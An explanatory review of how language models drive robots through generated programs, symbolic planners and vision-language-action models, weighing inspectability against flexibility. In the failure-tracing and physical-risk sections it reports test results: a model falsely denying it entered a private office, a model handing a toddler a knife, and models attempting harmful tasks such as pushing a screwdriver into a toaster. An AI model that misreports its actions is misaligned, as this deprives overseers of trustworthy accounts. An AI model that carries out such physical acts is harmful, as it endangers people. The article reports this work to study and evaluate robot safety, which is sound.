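# Generated code and symbolic planners for robots run by language models: transparency against flexibility

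## How language models are connected to robots

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text, and often images, and produces text in response to an instruction. Since about 2022, roboticists have used these models to turn everyday requests into robot behaviour. The output can be a list of steps, a computer program, a problem for a separate planning program to solve, or the movements themselves. Its form determines how much of the plan people can inspect before the robot moves, and limits how far the robot can go beyond what its engineers prepared. Forms that make the plan easier to inspect often make the robot less flexible.

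For most of the history of robotics, people wrote the programs by hand. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that write robot code, describes how engineers break a goal into subtasks, connect the perception software to the control software, and add explicit logic for the failures they run into. The resulting programs are interpretable and geometrically precise, but they take a long time to write and seldom carry over to another task. Most working robots are still programmed this way. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the number of industrial robots at around 5 million, most of which do one repetitive job such as spray-painting cars.

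### The parts of a robot system

A robot's cameras supply pixels, often with a distance for each one, and its joint sensors report angles, speeds and torques. Perception software turns these numbers into objects, places and states that a plan can refer to. In CaP-X, one neural network marks the pixels that match a phrase such as "red cube", and another points to the object that a phrase describes. Roboticists call tying a word to the right object, place or state *grounding*. A correct plan can still fail because of a grounding error. If the detector labels a bowl as a cup, for example, the robot will carry out the steps meant for the cup on the bowl.

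On the motion side, the bottom layer is low-level control, the fast loop that drives the motors so that the joints follow a path. Above it, a motion planner computes that path. It has to find joint angles that bring the gripper to a given point (a calculation called inverse kinematics) and keep the arm from hitting the table, the shelf or itself. A programmer can wrap any of this in a ready-made function, called a *primitive*, such as "detect object" or "move gripper to a point". A low-level primitive may only solve inverse kinematics, while a high-level one finds an object, grasps it and sets it down elsewhere in a single call. A *skill* is a complete behaviour, such as "pick up the cup", that a planner treats as one action. Some skills are hand-written code, and others are neural networks that learned from demonstrations or from trial and error.

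The language model is usually the top layer of the system. In *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models*, Song, Bai and colleagues (2025) divide such systems into high-level planning, low-level action and motor control, and stress that the top layer produces guidance, which the layers below still have to convert into motion. Speed is one reason to keep the layers separate. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) point out that large robot-control models compute a few times a second, while a robot needs commands tens of times a second. With separate layers, a slow planner delays the next decision but doesn't make the arm jerk.

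A *harness* is the software that connects the model to the robot. It passes observations to the model, offers it tools and executes what it writes. In *Embodied First Exam*, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 34% of the core tests in one harness and 22% in another. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore count the harness as part of what they measure.

### Four arrangements

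*Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) includes an instruction that can be used to compare several of these arrangements: "move the coke can a bit to the right".

In the simplest arrangement, the language model plans by listing skills in plain language. Its plan for the can has three steps: pick up the can, move a bit right, place the can. SayCan, an early system of this kind, combined two scores for each available skill, one for how well it fitted the instruction and one for how likely it was to work in the robot's current situation. Anyone can read such a plan, but it doesn't specify how far "a bit" is, and it works only if somebody has already built a skill that moves an object a bit to the right.

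The language model can instead write a program, a method that Liang and colleagues named code as policies. Their program for the can moves the gripper until the can is inside it, closes the gripper, reads the gripper's position, adds 0.1 to one coordinate, moves there and opens the gripper. The program expresses "a bit" as 0.1, which a reader can see and change. It calls primitives for detecting and moving, and nobody had to supply a skill for nudging things sideways.

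A third option pairs the language model with a *symbolic planner*, a search program that finds a sequence of actions leading from a formally described start to a goal described the same way. The model translates the request into a formal notation (PDDL is the standard one) or proposes a plan that the planner checks. The review *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) gives the example of AutoTAMP, which sends the translated request to a planner that tests whether the motions are geometrically possible for the arm. This approach produces a formal goal, a list of facts and a sequence of actions before the robot moves. In the can instruction, "to the right of" translates easily into a symbolic fact, but "a bit" is probably lost unless the person who defined the facts provided for distances.

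The last arrangement has no separate planner or program. Developers take a network that already handles images and text and train it further on robot data until it outputs movements. The result is a *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, a term that dates from RT-2, a model that wrote robot actions as text tokens. Kadam and Parsa write a VLA as a policy π(A | o), where the observation o contains camera images, the instruction and the state of the joints, and A is a "chunk" of the next several actions. The network receives a new observation after each chunk.

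The design determines whether the system produces readable text before the robot moves. Kadam and Parsa distinguish single networks, pairs in which a slow model passes internal features to a fast one, and hierarchies in which an upper model produces something legible for a separately trained lower one. This legible output can be a subtask in words or a path drawn across the camera image. Some single networks also write out their reasoning before they act. The description "no readable plan" therefore fits the plain design but not every design in the family.

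| Arrangement | Text before the robot moves | What people supply beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Model picks skills | A short list of steps in plain language | Every skill on the list |
| Model writes a program | Code, with its conditions, loops and numbers | Primitives, their documentation, often examples |
| Model works with a symbolic planner | A formal start and goal, and a sequence of actions | The facts and actions the planner knows, and a skill for each action |
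| Vision-language-action model | Often none; in some designs a subtask or reasoning in words | Robot demonstrations and other training data |

These four no longer cover everything. General-purpose language models have become good enough to steer a robot directly. The model looks at the camera images, sends a short batch of movements, and looks again. Before each batch runs, only the next few arm positions and any comments the model wrote exist, and there may be no plan for the whole task. Wang and colleagues let their agents choose between steering directly, writing a program and training a new network. In the attempts they sampled, 61% steered directly when the simulation paused to wait for the agent, while 97% used a program when the clock kept running. Designers who want a readable program may therefore have to require one, even when the model is able to write it.

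### What transparency consists of

An *inspectable plan* is one that a person can read or a program can check, and that the robot then executes. This definition combines four properties: a person can read the plan, the plan determines what the robot will do, software can check it, and somebody can trace a failure afterwards. An arrangement can have one of these properties without the others.

Anyone can read a list of steps, but reading a program requires knowing the programming language, and fewer people can read a formal planning problem. Liang and colleagues call their generated plans interpretable because they are code. This claim concerns the form of the plans and doesn't establish whether anyone who reads the code will notice what is wrong with it.

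Plans that look alike can differ in how much they determine what the robot does. A computer runs a program exactly as written, but a person reading it beforehand doesn't know what values perception will return. A list of skills fixes the order of events and leaves the motion to each skill. When a VLA writes out its reasoning, the text may have no effect on the movement. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that reflects how the network arrived at its action. By their criterion, if "keep lane" is overwritten with "turn right" in the model's text, a faithful model must steer right.

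The formulas show why a model can fail this test. In Foutter and colleagues' general form, the action depends on both the written reasoning and the observation, so the network can produce sensible text and ignore it. In Kadam and Parsa's formula for a hierarchy, the lower model receives the images and the intermediate text but not the original instruction, so the instruction can reach the arm only through text a person can read, though the images still reach it directly. Foutter and colleagues also had an annotator compare two versions of a driving model on 200 scenes, and found that the better-trained version often drove closer to the expert's path even where its stated reasoning had not improved. They call the link inconclusive, and results from driving may not apply to manipulation. Still, *Do What You Say* (2025) describes the same kind of gap for robots, between a model's written plan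 and the physical outcome of its actions.

Software can check a plan only if the plan's form has rules. In a plain-language list, a checker can confirm that each line names an existing skill, but little else. A symbolic planner can test every action against the conditions specified for it. Programs fall somewhere between the two. Liang and colleagues' system rejects code that contains certain risky Python commands, which protects the computer but does not check whether the robot's arm will hit a shelf. Song and colleagues warn that generated code may contain unsafe sequences of actions or ignore physical constraints, and they call for checks before the program runs and monitoring while it runs.

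Tracing a failure starts with finding where it happened. Wang and colleagues split each task into stages, each defined by a state of the world. For putting a tomato into a closed fridge, the fridge is open, then the tomato is inside, then the fridge is closed again. This method works however the model is connected to the robot, because it needs no access to the plan, but it doesn't show why the failure happened. Explaining the failure requires a record of what the system did and why. Asking the model is a poor substitute. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) report in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* that Claude Fable 5.1, controlling a simulated robot, denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs although it knew or suspected that it had. A model without language output provides even less evidence. In RoboHarm, a test of dangerous instructions on real robot arms, the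 VLA MolmoAct2 had no way to refuse in words, so its failures to complete a harmful task do not count as evidence of caution, as Digital Trends notes in *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing*.

### What flexibility consists of

A second paper with the title *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), on experiments with a UR5 robot arm, describes the trade-off in the usual way: modular systems are interpretable and controllable but are limited to predefined tasks and need heavy engineering, while VLAs may generalise but are harder to interpret. This is roughly right, but "flexibility" covers at least five abilities: following new instructions, coping with new objects and scenes, recovering from surprises, moving to a new robot, and producing behaviour that nobody supplied as a skill.

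Language models handle new instructions well because they have seen so many ways of phrasing a request. It is less clear that VLAs handle them as well. VLAs often succeed when someone rewords the task, but *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) treats how strongly they connect words to actions as an open question. Handling new objects and scenes depends more on perception. A program can use only what its detectors report, and Liang and colleagues' detectors could not report that a path was "bumpy". VLAs have no such fixed vocabulary, yet Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

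Whether a robot can recover when something goes wrong depends on whether the system checks its surroundings again after the robot has started. Early planners that chose from a list of skills did not do this. Inner Monologue later fed scene descriptions and human comments back to the language model so that it could revise the plan. A program can include a loop that retries a step, but the loop handles only the problems its author anticipated. A vision-language-action model (VLA) receives new images with every chunk of actions by design, though it may still respond poorly to them.

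Adapting a program to a new robot partly involves replacing the primitives it calls. Liang and colleagues got this to work but described it as brittle. Fu and colleagues say that vision-language-action models need new data and retraining for an unfamiliar robot. Developers have been trying to reduce that need by pooling training data from different robots, and one such collection covers 22 robot types.

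The drawback of a readable plan is easiest to see in the last ability, producing behaviour nobody supplied. A symbolic planner can combine its actions in new orders but cannot invent one. How much new behaviour a program can produce depends on the size of its primitives. Fu and colleagues found that high-level primitives raise success but narrow what a model can express, while small ones let it build, for example, its own fallback for when an object detector finds nothing. VLAs can fold shirts, which is very hard to write as a program, but someone had to demonstrate the folding many times.

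### Why physical errors raise the stakes

A chatbot's wrong answer causes harm only if a person acts on it, but a robot acts by itself and, as Wang and colleagues note, often cannot undo what it has done. Small error rates also add up. Rachman and colleagues give the example of a robot that behaves as intended 99% of the time, which would make 100 mistakes a day if it made 10,000 movements.

A language model that behaves well in conversation may not behave well when it controls a robot. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested Claude models in everyday situations, first in text and then in control of a simulated robot. The models were nearly always harmless in text, but with the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so this figure does not estimate everyday risk. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms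 attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports that in RoboHarm, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra attempted harmful tasks, such as pushing a screwdriver into a toaster, in 158 of 160 trials.

An inspectable plan offers a chance to stop such an action before it begins, provided that someone or something checks the plan and that the plan actually controls the arm. This is a strong argument for readable plans, but flexibility can also make a robot safer. A robot that follows an approved plan after a child has walked into its path is dangerous because it cannot adapt.

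An ordinary household instruction like "put the mug in the cupboard" raises most of these issues. It omits that the cupboard is closed and that the mug may be full.

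## Robot programs written by a language model: what a reader can see

To write a program for "put the mug in the cupboard", a language model needs the names of the robot's functions and some indication of what programs for it look like. Liang and colleagues put both into the prompt, the text a model receives before it starts writing, and did not train the model further. Their method, code as policies, is simple enough for a reader to follow from the instruction to the robot's first movement.

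### From instruction to running code

The prompt opens with hints, mostly import statements, which are the lines a Python program uses to load functions from elsewhere. They list the perception and control functions available. Examples follow, each pairing an instruction with the code that carries it out. The instruction is a comment, a line that starts with "#" and that the computer ignores. The user's new instruction goes at the end as one more comment, and the model writes the code that would plausibly follow it. The system can add each instruction and its code to the prompt, so that the model can use them to interpret a later request such as "undo the last action".

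Names matter a great deal because the model often has little other information. In one example, it called a function named `get_obj_bbox_xyxy` without any description of what the function returned, and correctly inferred from the name that it would receive the corners of a box around the object. The examples in the prompt matter just as much, and Liang and colleagues warn that a bug in one of them makes the generated code unreliable.

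The model may also call a function that doesn't exist yet. The system searches the generated code for undefined names and passes each one to a separate prompt for writing functions. It then searches each new function in the same way until every name is defined. For example, a request for blocks above a certain size can produce a function that filters objects by area, and then another that calculates the area of a single object.

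Before running a program, the system rejects it if it contains import statements, names beginning with two underscores, or calls to `exec` or `eval`, two Python commands that run text as code. The system then runs the program with `exec` and gives it two dictionaries. One holds every function the program may call. The other starts empty and collects the variables and functions the program creates. Liang and colleagues also set the model to always choose the most likely continuation, so in principle the same prompt gives the same program each time. The method has no step at which a person approves the code, although one could be added.

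### A program for the mug

Here is an invented program for the mug, in the style of Liang and colleagues' examples.

```python
# put the mug in the cupboard.
mug = detect("mug")
cupboard = detect("cupboard")
if is_full(mug):
    say("The mug is full. Please empty it first.")
else:
    tries = 0
    while not is_open(cupboard) and tries < 3:
        pull_door(cupboard, speed=0.10)
        tries = tries + 1
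    if is_open(cupboard):
        grasp(mug)
        move_to(inside(cupboard), speed=0.15)
        release()
    else:
        say("I could not open the cupboard.")
```

The comment at the top is the instruction. The next two lines call the perception software and store what it returns. If the mug is full, the robot asks someone to empty it and does nothing else. Otherwise, the program sets a counter to zero and the robot pulls the door at most three times, checking before each pull whether it is already open. If the door is open by then, the robot grasps the mug, carries it to a point inside the cupboard and lets go. If the door is still shut, the robot reports this and leaves the mug alone.

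A reader who knows a little Python can see that the program handles the door before the mug, which is the right order for a robot with one arm, and that the loop cannot run forever. The speeds are written in the code, so anyone who thinks 0.15 is too fast for a kitchen can lower it. When a user of Liang and colleagues' system asked for the same movement "but faster", the model raised the speed from 0.1 to 0.2.

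Readers need some background knowledge to understand even the numbers. The program doesn't give the unit of speed, which is probably metres per second. Directions are harder to interpret, because moving right means adding to the x coordinate in some of Liang and colleagues' examples and to the y coordinate in others. A reader who doesn't know how the engineers laid out the axes can't tell whether `y + 0.1` means right or left.

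The calls hide much more. `detect("mug")` doesn't show which mug the robot will choose if there are two. Liang and colleagues' tabletop system could handle only scenes without duplicate objects, because it had no good way to keep track of them. One of their detectors also found blocks more reliably under the word "square" than under the word "block", which no reader could guess from the code. Software has to estimate `is_full(mug)` from a camera image, although the call looks like a plain fact.

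The call `grasp(mug)` doesn't show where the fingers go, how hard they squeeze or whether the mug tilts. Fu and colleagues describe a case in which the function that proposes a grasp returned a point about 10 cm from the robot's base, although the cube was about 70 cm away. The line that called the function was correct. The mug program has a related weakness, because it looks for the mug only once, at the start. If the opening door knocks the mug aside, `grasp(mug)` may reach for the old position or look again, depending on how `grasp` is written.

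Liang and colleagues explain on their project page that the generated programs combine several prompts by calling functions with arguments in ordinary language. For example, a program might call `parse_obj` with the phrase "the left most block", and a separately prompted model then writes the code that finds the block. That code is readable too, but it doesn't exist until the main program is running, so someone who reads the main program beforehand sees only the phrase.

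### A program that reads well and fails

The next version is shorter, and many people would find it clearer.

```python
# put the mug in the cupboard.
mug = detect("mug")
cupboard = detect("cupboard")
# pick up the mug carefully
grasp(mug)
# move it to the shelf inside the cupboard
move_to(inside(cupboard), speed=0.15)
# let go once the mug is safely on the shelf
release()
```

The program never opens the cupboard, although every line is correct and the comments are reassuring. If the door is shut, the arm will push the mug against it, unless `move_to` checks for obstacles. The last comment describes a condition, "once the mug is safely on the shelf", that the code never checks, so the robot will open its gripper wherever the arm has stopped. To notice the missing step, a reader has to know that the door is closed and realize that the program needs a line to open it.

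Fu and colleagues asked a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to write a program to stack a red cube on a green one. The program found both cubes, calculated a position 5 cm above the green one and moved the gripper there without first picking up the red one. It then opened the gripper, with a comment explaining that this would release the red cube. After further training by trial and error in simulation, the same model included the grasp and calculated the height from the size of the cubes.

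*ProgPrompt* (Singh, Blukis and colleagues, 2022), an early method, partly addresses this problem. It too gave the model imported actions and example programs, but it added a list of the objects in the scene and encouraged the model to write assertions. An assertion checks that some condition holds, and here it is followed by an action to take if it doesn't. In the program for putting salmon in a microwave, the robot checks that it is holding the salmon, that it is close to the microwave and that the microwave is open. If the microwave is closed, the robot opens it. The same kind of line would fix the mug program and make its assumption about the door visible to a reader.

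How reliable an assertion is depends on how it is checked. In the simulated household, Singh and colleagues took the relevant facts from the simulator and asked a language model whether the assertion held. They left assertions out on a physical arm because they could not track the state of the scene reliably enough. The model can also fail to write the right assertion. One failure they list is a plan that finds an object in a cabinet but doesn't open the cabinet to get it.

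### Short programs and long ones

Both mug programs are short because somebody else wrote `grasp` and `pull_door`. Fu and colleagues compared high-level primitives like these with the low-level ones underneath. With the low-level set, the model has to write code that finds the object's pixels, turns them into points in space, converts those from the camera's coordinates to the robot's, chooses a grasp, solves for the joint angles and moves the joints. A reader can see all these steps in the program, but the program is much harder to read.

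One example is a program of about a hundred lines that checks whether the robot has lifted a red cube and tries again if it hasn't. The program treats the cube as lifted if the average height of the cube's visible points is above 0.15. A reviewer has to find that number in the middle of the code and know that the table is at a height of roughly zero.

In return, the model can produce behaviour that the high-level set has no function for. Fu and colleagues describe a program that overrides the grasp planner's ranking, on the grounds that grasping from above is more reliable on a table than grasping from the side. The program checks the planner's suggestions from highest score to lowest and takes the first that points steeply enough downwards. If none does, it uses the highest-scoring grasp. An engineer who had wrapped the planner in a single `grasp` function would have fixed the rule for choosing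 a grasp in advance, for every task.

The same listing also shows how hard such code is to review. A comment gives the limit as a downward tilt of at least 60 degrees, but the test accepts anything steeper than 30 degrees below the horizontal, and it takes some trigonometry to notice this. The program also prints that it is evaluating the top ten candidates, but the loop goes through as many as twenty. Neither mismatch necessarily causes a failure, but a reader who relied on the comment or the message would be wrong about what the robot does.

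Functions offer a middle ground between the two levels. Liang and colleagues point out that code is easier to read when details sit in separate functions with descriptive names. Their system encourages this with a step that fills in missing functions. Fu and colleagues collected the functions that models had written in successful runs and had a model pick out the ones that kept recurring, which gave a library of nine. A reviewer could read those nine carefully once and afterwards treat them as known, but they are as opaque as any other primitive to anyone who hasn't read them.

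The level of the primitives largely determines whose work a reader has to trust. If the program uses high-level primitives, the reader relies on the engineers who built and tested functions such as `grasp`, whereas low-level primitives leave the reader to check geometry that a language model has just written. For a person who has to approve a program before each run, a short program built from high-level primitives is probably the only realistic option.

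### Programs that change while the robot works

So far, the program has always been finished before the robot moves. Newer agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop, write some code, run it, look at the result and revise the code. In the benchmark *RobotWorld* (2026), a generated program controls the robot for a limited number of steps and can stop earlier if it meets an error or a stopping condition. The agent can then change the program or go back to sending movements directly.

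Suppose such an agent gets the mug instruction. It first writes code that has the robot look around, and learns that the cupboard is closed. It then writes a second piece to open the door, and a third to move a kettle it finds in front of the mug. When someone approves the first piece, the agent hasn't written the other two. They could approve each piece in turn, but they would have to stay with the robot and keep up with a changing scene. The agent is less likely to forget the door, because it writes the later code after seeing it. Writing the code in stages therefore improves the plan but leaves less of it to read in advance.

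More of the inspection therefore happens while the robot is working. Fu and colleagues built a chat interface for this purpose. It shows the agent's description of the scene, its code, and the result of each call as the code runs, including the outlines that the perception software draws around objects and the view from the robot's wrist camera. A person watching might see that `detect("mug")` has outlined a bowl, which the code alone would not show. Users can also type comments between rounds. When the robot missed an apple, a user wrote that it had grasped too high, and the agent changed the code and succeeded on the next attempt.

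After a run, the reader has a log. In the system described in *EmbodiedEvo* (2026), the host software saves the code the agent submitted, the camera images, a video and any error messages. The agent can read these records but cannot change them, so an investigator doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of events. Some faults show up only in records of the movement itself. For example, a reader couldn't tell from `move_to(inside(cupboard))` whether the movement creates a pinch point, where parts of the arm come close enough together to trap a hand. The checking software in *RoboCritics* (2026) looks for such hazards in the path the robot took.

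Research on ordinary software suggests that reviewing generated code is ongoing work rather than a single approval. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers start supervising a coding agent when they configure it and plan the work, and keep verifying as the work proceeds. Reading everything is difficult partly because there is so much code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a practitioner who reported that a week's code changes had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. Robot programs are usually far shorter, but the reviewer may have to read them while the arm is idle.

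Two recent designs again give reviewers something to read before the robot starts a task. One of them, described in *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026), keeps a lasting collection of tools that coding agents write, test and improve. During a task, a model picks a tool, sets its parameters, and chooses again once the tool has finished. A reviewer can study each tool beforehand, but not the order in which the model will use them.

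*ACE-CaP-0* (2026) also fixes the order. A coding agent, Claude Opus 5.5, develops a program for one task on the real robot. It can ask a person to guide the arms through the task, or try an idea in simulation first. The developers then freeze the program, and no model or person takes part in later runs. The program still reads the cameras, so the positions it calculates change with the scene, but its rules stay the same. Someone can therefore review the whole program before those runs begin. However, the robot moves under many unreviewed drafts during development, and the finished program does only one task. A household that switched to a cupboard with a sliding door would probably need a new round of development.

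### How far code is interpretable

Song and colleagues, like Liang and colleagues, claim that generated programs are interpretable. The claim holds up well in one respect, because the code determines what the robot does. If someone deletes the line that opens the door, the robot won't open the door. The reasoning that a vision-language-action model writes out is not guaranteed to determine the robot's actions.

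This advantage applies only to the lines that run. Comments and printed messages, like the model's written reasoning, have no effect on the action. The advantage is also smaller when a condition depends on another model. Fu and colleagues' agents can call a function that sends an image and a question to a vision-language model, and the program then acts on the answer. A reader can see the question and what the program will do for each answer, but not what the answer will be or why.

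Whether people understand the code is a separate matter, and for a long time researchers mostly assumed that they would. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023) reports no known systematic evaluation of that assumption and proposes an inexpensive one. A language model describes a program in plain language, another model tries to rebuild the program from the description, and the score measures how similar the two programs are. Deliberately obscured programs, used as the less interpretable cases, scored lower. The test measures how easy a program is to describe, so the mug program without the door would probably score very well.

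Liang and colleagues wrote that they could not tell beforehand whether a response would be correct. One of their experiments shows why reading the code may not settle the question. They had the model write a controller that balances a pole on a cart. Without certain hints, the function it wrote could look reasonable but fail, for instance because it returned a continuous value where the simulator expected only "left" or "right". In a blog post about the work, *Robots That Write Their Own Code*, Liang and Zeng (2022) warned that programs could cause unintended behaviour on physical hardware unless someone checked them by hand for each run. They suggested limiting the primitives a program can use, but added that new combinations of known primitives might not be equally safe. For example, grasping a mug and moving an arm may each be harmless, but moving a full mug over a laptop could spill liquid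 on it.

Several of the other limits from 2022 have eased. Liang and colleagues' system performed poorly on instructions much longer or more complex than its examples, and they doubted that it could "build a house with the blocks". Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, report that a general-purpose agent can use a physical robot to build block structures from pictures of the goal. Automatic program repair has also improved. In 2022 it gave inconsistent results and sometimes changed a function's purpose, so Liang and colleagues did not use it. Fu and colleagues found that most models did better when they could read their programs' error messages and printed output and try again.

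The 2022 system also assumed that every instruction was feasible. Agents that examine the scene first can now deal with some unstated obstacles. Fu and colleagues asked an agent to put a blue cube on top of a yellow one. The blue cube was at the bottom of a tower, with the yellow cube above it and a green one on top. A vision-language model described the tower before any code was written, and the agent took it apart in the right order. A closed cupboard is a similar unstated obstacle.

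Early programs could test only for what a detector could name. That limit on vocabulary has loosened because programs can now query a vision-language model about almost anything visible, but the reader cannot inspect the model's judgement. The language models that write these programs can also build far more from low-level primitives than before, though as *ACE-CaP-0* notes, what a program can do still depends on the interfaces it can call.

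Reading a program is still not enough to establish that it will work. The ACE-CaP team froze their programs and ran each one 30 times to measure how well it worked. One program for plugging in a charger, which the agent had refined entirely in simulation, failed every time on the real robot before picking up the plug, probably because the real depth camera has blind regions at close range and the simulated one did not. A reviewer could have read every line of that program without finding a fault.

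## Symbolic planners combined with language models: what is guaranteed

A Python program for the mug can leave out the step of opening the cupboard door and still run, because Python has no rule that a mug can't pass through a closed door. A symbolic planner works from a domain model that includes such rules, so software can find the missing step without help from a reader, and can even prove that a plan contains no mistake of this kind. However, the proof applies only to the domain model, which may not match the kitchen where the robot works.

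### The planning problem

A *state* is a set of facts, such as "the mug is on the counter" and "the hand is empty". An *action* a comes with the facts it requires, pre(a), the facts it adds, add(a), and the facts it deletes, del(a). It applies in a state s if s contains every fact in pre(a), and it turns s into

s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a).

Applying an action removes the deleted facts from the state and inserts the added ones. A planning problem consists of a starting state, the available actions and a goal, which is a set of facts that must hold at the end. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if the first action applies in the starting state, each later action applies in the state produced by the previous one, and the final state contains all the goal facts.

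Practical systems extend this a little. For instance, *PDDL-ART* (Kamale and Berenson, 2026) lets a precondition require that a fact be false. Planners also commonly assume that any fact not listed in the state is false. *A Framework for Neurosymbolic Robot Action Planning using Large Language Models* (Capitanelli and Mastrogiovanni, 2023) explains this closed-world assumption.

PDDL splits the problem into two files. The domain file contains the facts and actions and can stay the same across tasks, while the problem file contains the objects, starting state and goal. Here is an invented version for the mug, without the usual headers.

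```lisp
; domain: what the robot can do
(:action open-door
  :parameters (?c)
  :precondition (and (has-door ?c) (hand-empty))
  :effect (open ?c))

(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x ?from)
  :precondition (and (portable ?x) (on ?x ?from) (hand-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (not (on ?x ?from)) (not (hand-empty))))

(:action put-on
  :parameters (?x ?s)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (surface ?s))
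  :effect (and (on ?x ?s) (hand-empty) (not (holding ?x))))

(:action place-in
  :parameters (?x ?c)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (open ?c))
  :effect (and (in ?x ?c) (hand-empty) (not (holding ?x))))

; problem: this kitchen, now
(:objects mug counter cupboard)
(:init (portable mug) (on mug counter) (surface counter)
       (has-door cupboard) (hand-empty))
(:goal (in mug cupboard))
```

Names with a question mark are placeholders, which the planner fills with objects. (Planning researchers call this "grounding" too, but it involves no perception.) An effect with "not" deletes a fact. The starting state doesn't list `(open cupboard)`, so the cupboard counts as closed.

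Suppose a language model proposes picking up the mug and then placing it in the cupboard. A checking program goes through the steps in order. The first step applies, and afterwards the state contains `(holding mug)` but no longer `(hand-empty)`. The second step requires both `(holding mug)` and `(open cupboard)`. Because the state doesn't contain `(open cupboard)`, the checker rejects the plan and can report the missing fact.

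The planner has to search for a corrected plan. It puts "open the cupboard" first, before the robot picks up the mug and places it in the cupboard. The new step can't go immediately before the rejected one, because `open-door` needs an empty hand and the robot is holding the mug by then. In the corrected order, each step's preconditions hold when the robot reaches it, and the goal holds at the end.

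### A correct plan that spills the coffee

A planner is *sound* if every plan it returns is valid, and *complete* if it finds a plan whenever a valid one exists. Many planners are both, and some also guarantee the best plan by some measure, such as the fewest steps. Such strong guarantees are rare in robotics, but completeness assumes the planner has enough time. A complete planner stopped after three minutes may miss a plan that exists.

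Suppose the mug is full of coffee. The planner returns the same three steps, the checker accepts them, and the robot spills coffee over the shelf. Neither program has made an error, because the domain model has no fact for "full" and so represents a full mug and an empty one as the same state. Kamale and Berenson write that soundness and completeness hold "with respect to the provided model".

An engineer can add a fact `(full ?x)` and let `pick-up` apply only to things that are not full. With that rule, the planner finds no plan for a full mug, since no action can empty it and the robot may not lift it to pour it out. The engineer needs to add another action, perhaps one that carries a mug level or one that asks a person to empty it, and the camera software needs a way to detect whether a mug is full. Even then, the shelf may have no free space. AI researchers call the difficulty of listing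 every condition an action depends on the qualification problem. John McCarthy's example was crossing a river in a rowboat, which requires that the oars and rowlocks be present, be unbroken and fit each other, and anyone can think of further conditions.

Errors in a domain model can make it too permissive or too restrictive. If the model leaves out a precondition, the planner returns plans that are valid in the model but fail in the kitchen. If it leaves out an action or a true fact, or adds a needless precondition, the planner may report that a feasible task is impossible. This is a nuisance, but the robot stays still. Missing preconditions are therefore usually worse for safety, and the planner's output doesn't reveal them.

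### When the language model only translates

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest way to combine the two. A human expert writes the domain file in advance. The language model receives the user's request and one worked example of a request with its problem file, and writes a new problem file. An ordinary planner solves the problem, and either the language model translates the plan into English or the system sends the actions straight to the robot. Liu and colleagues compare this to a robot bartender. It is reasonable to tell the robot which actions it can take and leave it to work out how to mix a new drink.

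The planning in this design is sound, so errors arise in the translation into PDDL. In one example, GPT-4 had to describe five stacked blocks without a worked example. It used a fact called `empty` that the domain file did not contain, and it left out that the bottom block was on the table. Software can catch the invented fact by comparing the problem file with the domain file. The omission is harder to catch because the file is still valid PDDL. Under the closed-world assumption, it describes a world in which the bottom block is not on the table. GPT-4 produced a working file once it had an example. Most of the remaining failures came from faulty problem files. In a floor-painting task, some files failed to connect neighbouring tiles, which made the problem unsolvable.

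A wrong goal is more dangerous than a missing fact. If the language model turned the mug request into `(open cupboard)`, the planner would return a provably correct plan for opening the cupboard, and the robot would stop once it was open. *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) identifies this as a key limitation of systems that translate requests into formal logic, because the translation is not guaranteed to be correct and the plan may therefore not satisfy the original instruction.

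A person can check a one-line goal such as `(in mug cupboard)` against the request in a few seconds. Checking a list of fifty starting facts against the actual kitchen is much more tedious. Reviewers should also read the planner's own list of actions, because the English version at the end is a language model's paraphrase and may differ from what the robot will do.

### When the language model proposes and other software checks

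In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue that using a language model only for translation wastes its broad but unreliable knowledge and restricts the system to problems that a symbolic planner can express and solve. In their LLM-Modulo framework, the language model proposes whole plans, and programs called critics evaluate each one.

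Hard critics test correctness. One might use the standard program VAL to check preconditions and effects against a domain model. Others check timing or resource use, or run the plan in a simulator. Soft critics assess style or a user's preferences, and may themselves be language models. Most critics need the plan in a special format, so a language model converts it. A controller combines the critics' feedback into a new prompt. This feedback can be a bare rejection, one error, a complete list of errors or a suggested correction. The loop repeats at least until every hard critic accepts the plan.

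In this arrangement, the hard critics guarantee soundness by rejecting any invalid plan the language model proposes. Completeness depends on the language model, because the critics can accept a valid plan only if the model proposes it. On a blocks puzzle with disguised names, GPT-4 seldom found a valid plan even with the critics' help, but every plan the system returned was correct according to its domain model.

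Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of the planning loop itself. Experts help to write the domain model once, and users clarify each problem once. Having people correct every plan would take too much time, and a person who keeps prompting the model may steer it to the answer without noticing, as the owner of Clever Hans did with his horse, which seemed to do arithmetic. The paper compares the critics to the specialists in NASA mission planning, who each certify that they have no objection from their own point of view.

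The guarantee covers only what the critics check. If no critic checks for hot liquids, none will reject a plan because of hot coffee. The guarantee also applies only to the version of the plan that the critics receive. For example, the language model might add an obvious step, such as "open the cupboard", while rewriting its proposal for VAL. If the robot then carries out the original proposal, it runs a plan that VAL has not approved. The robot should run exactly the version that the critics checked.

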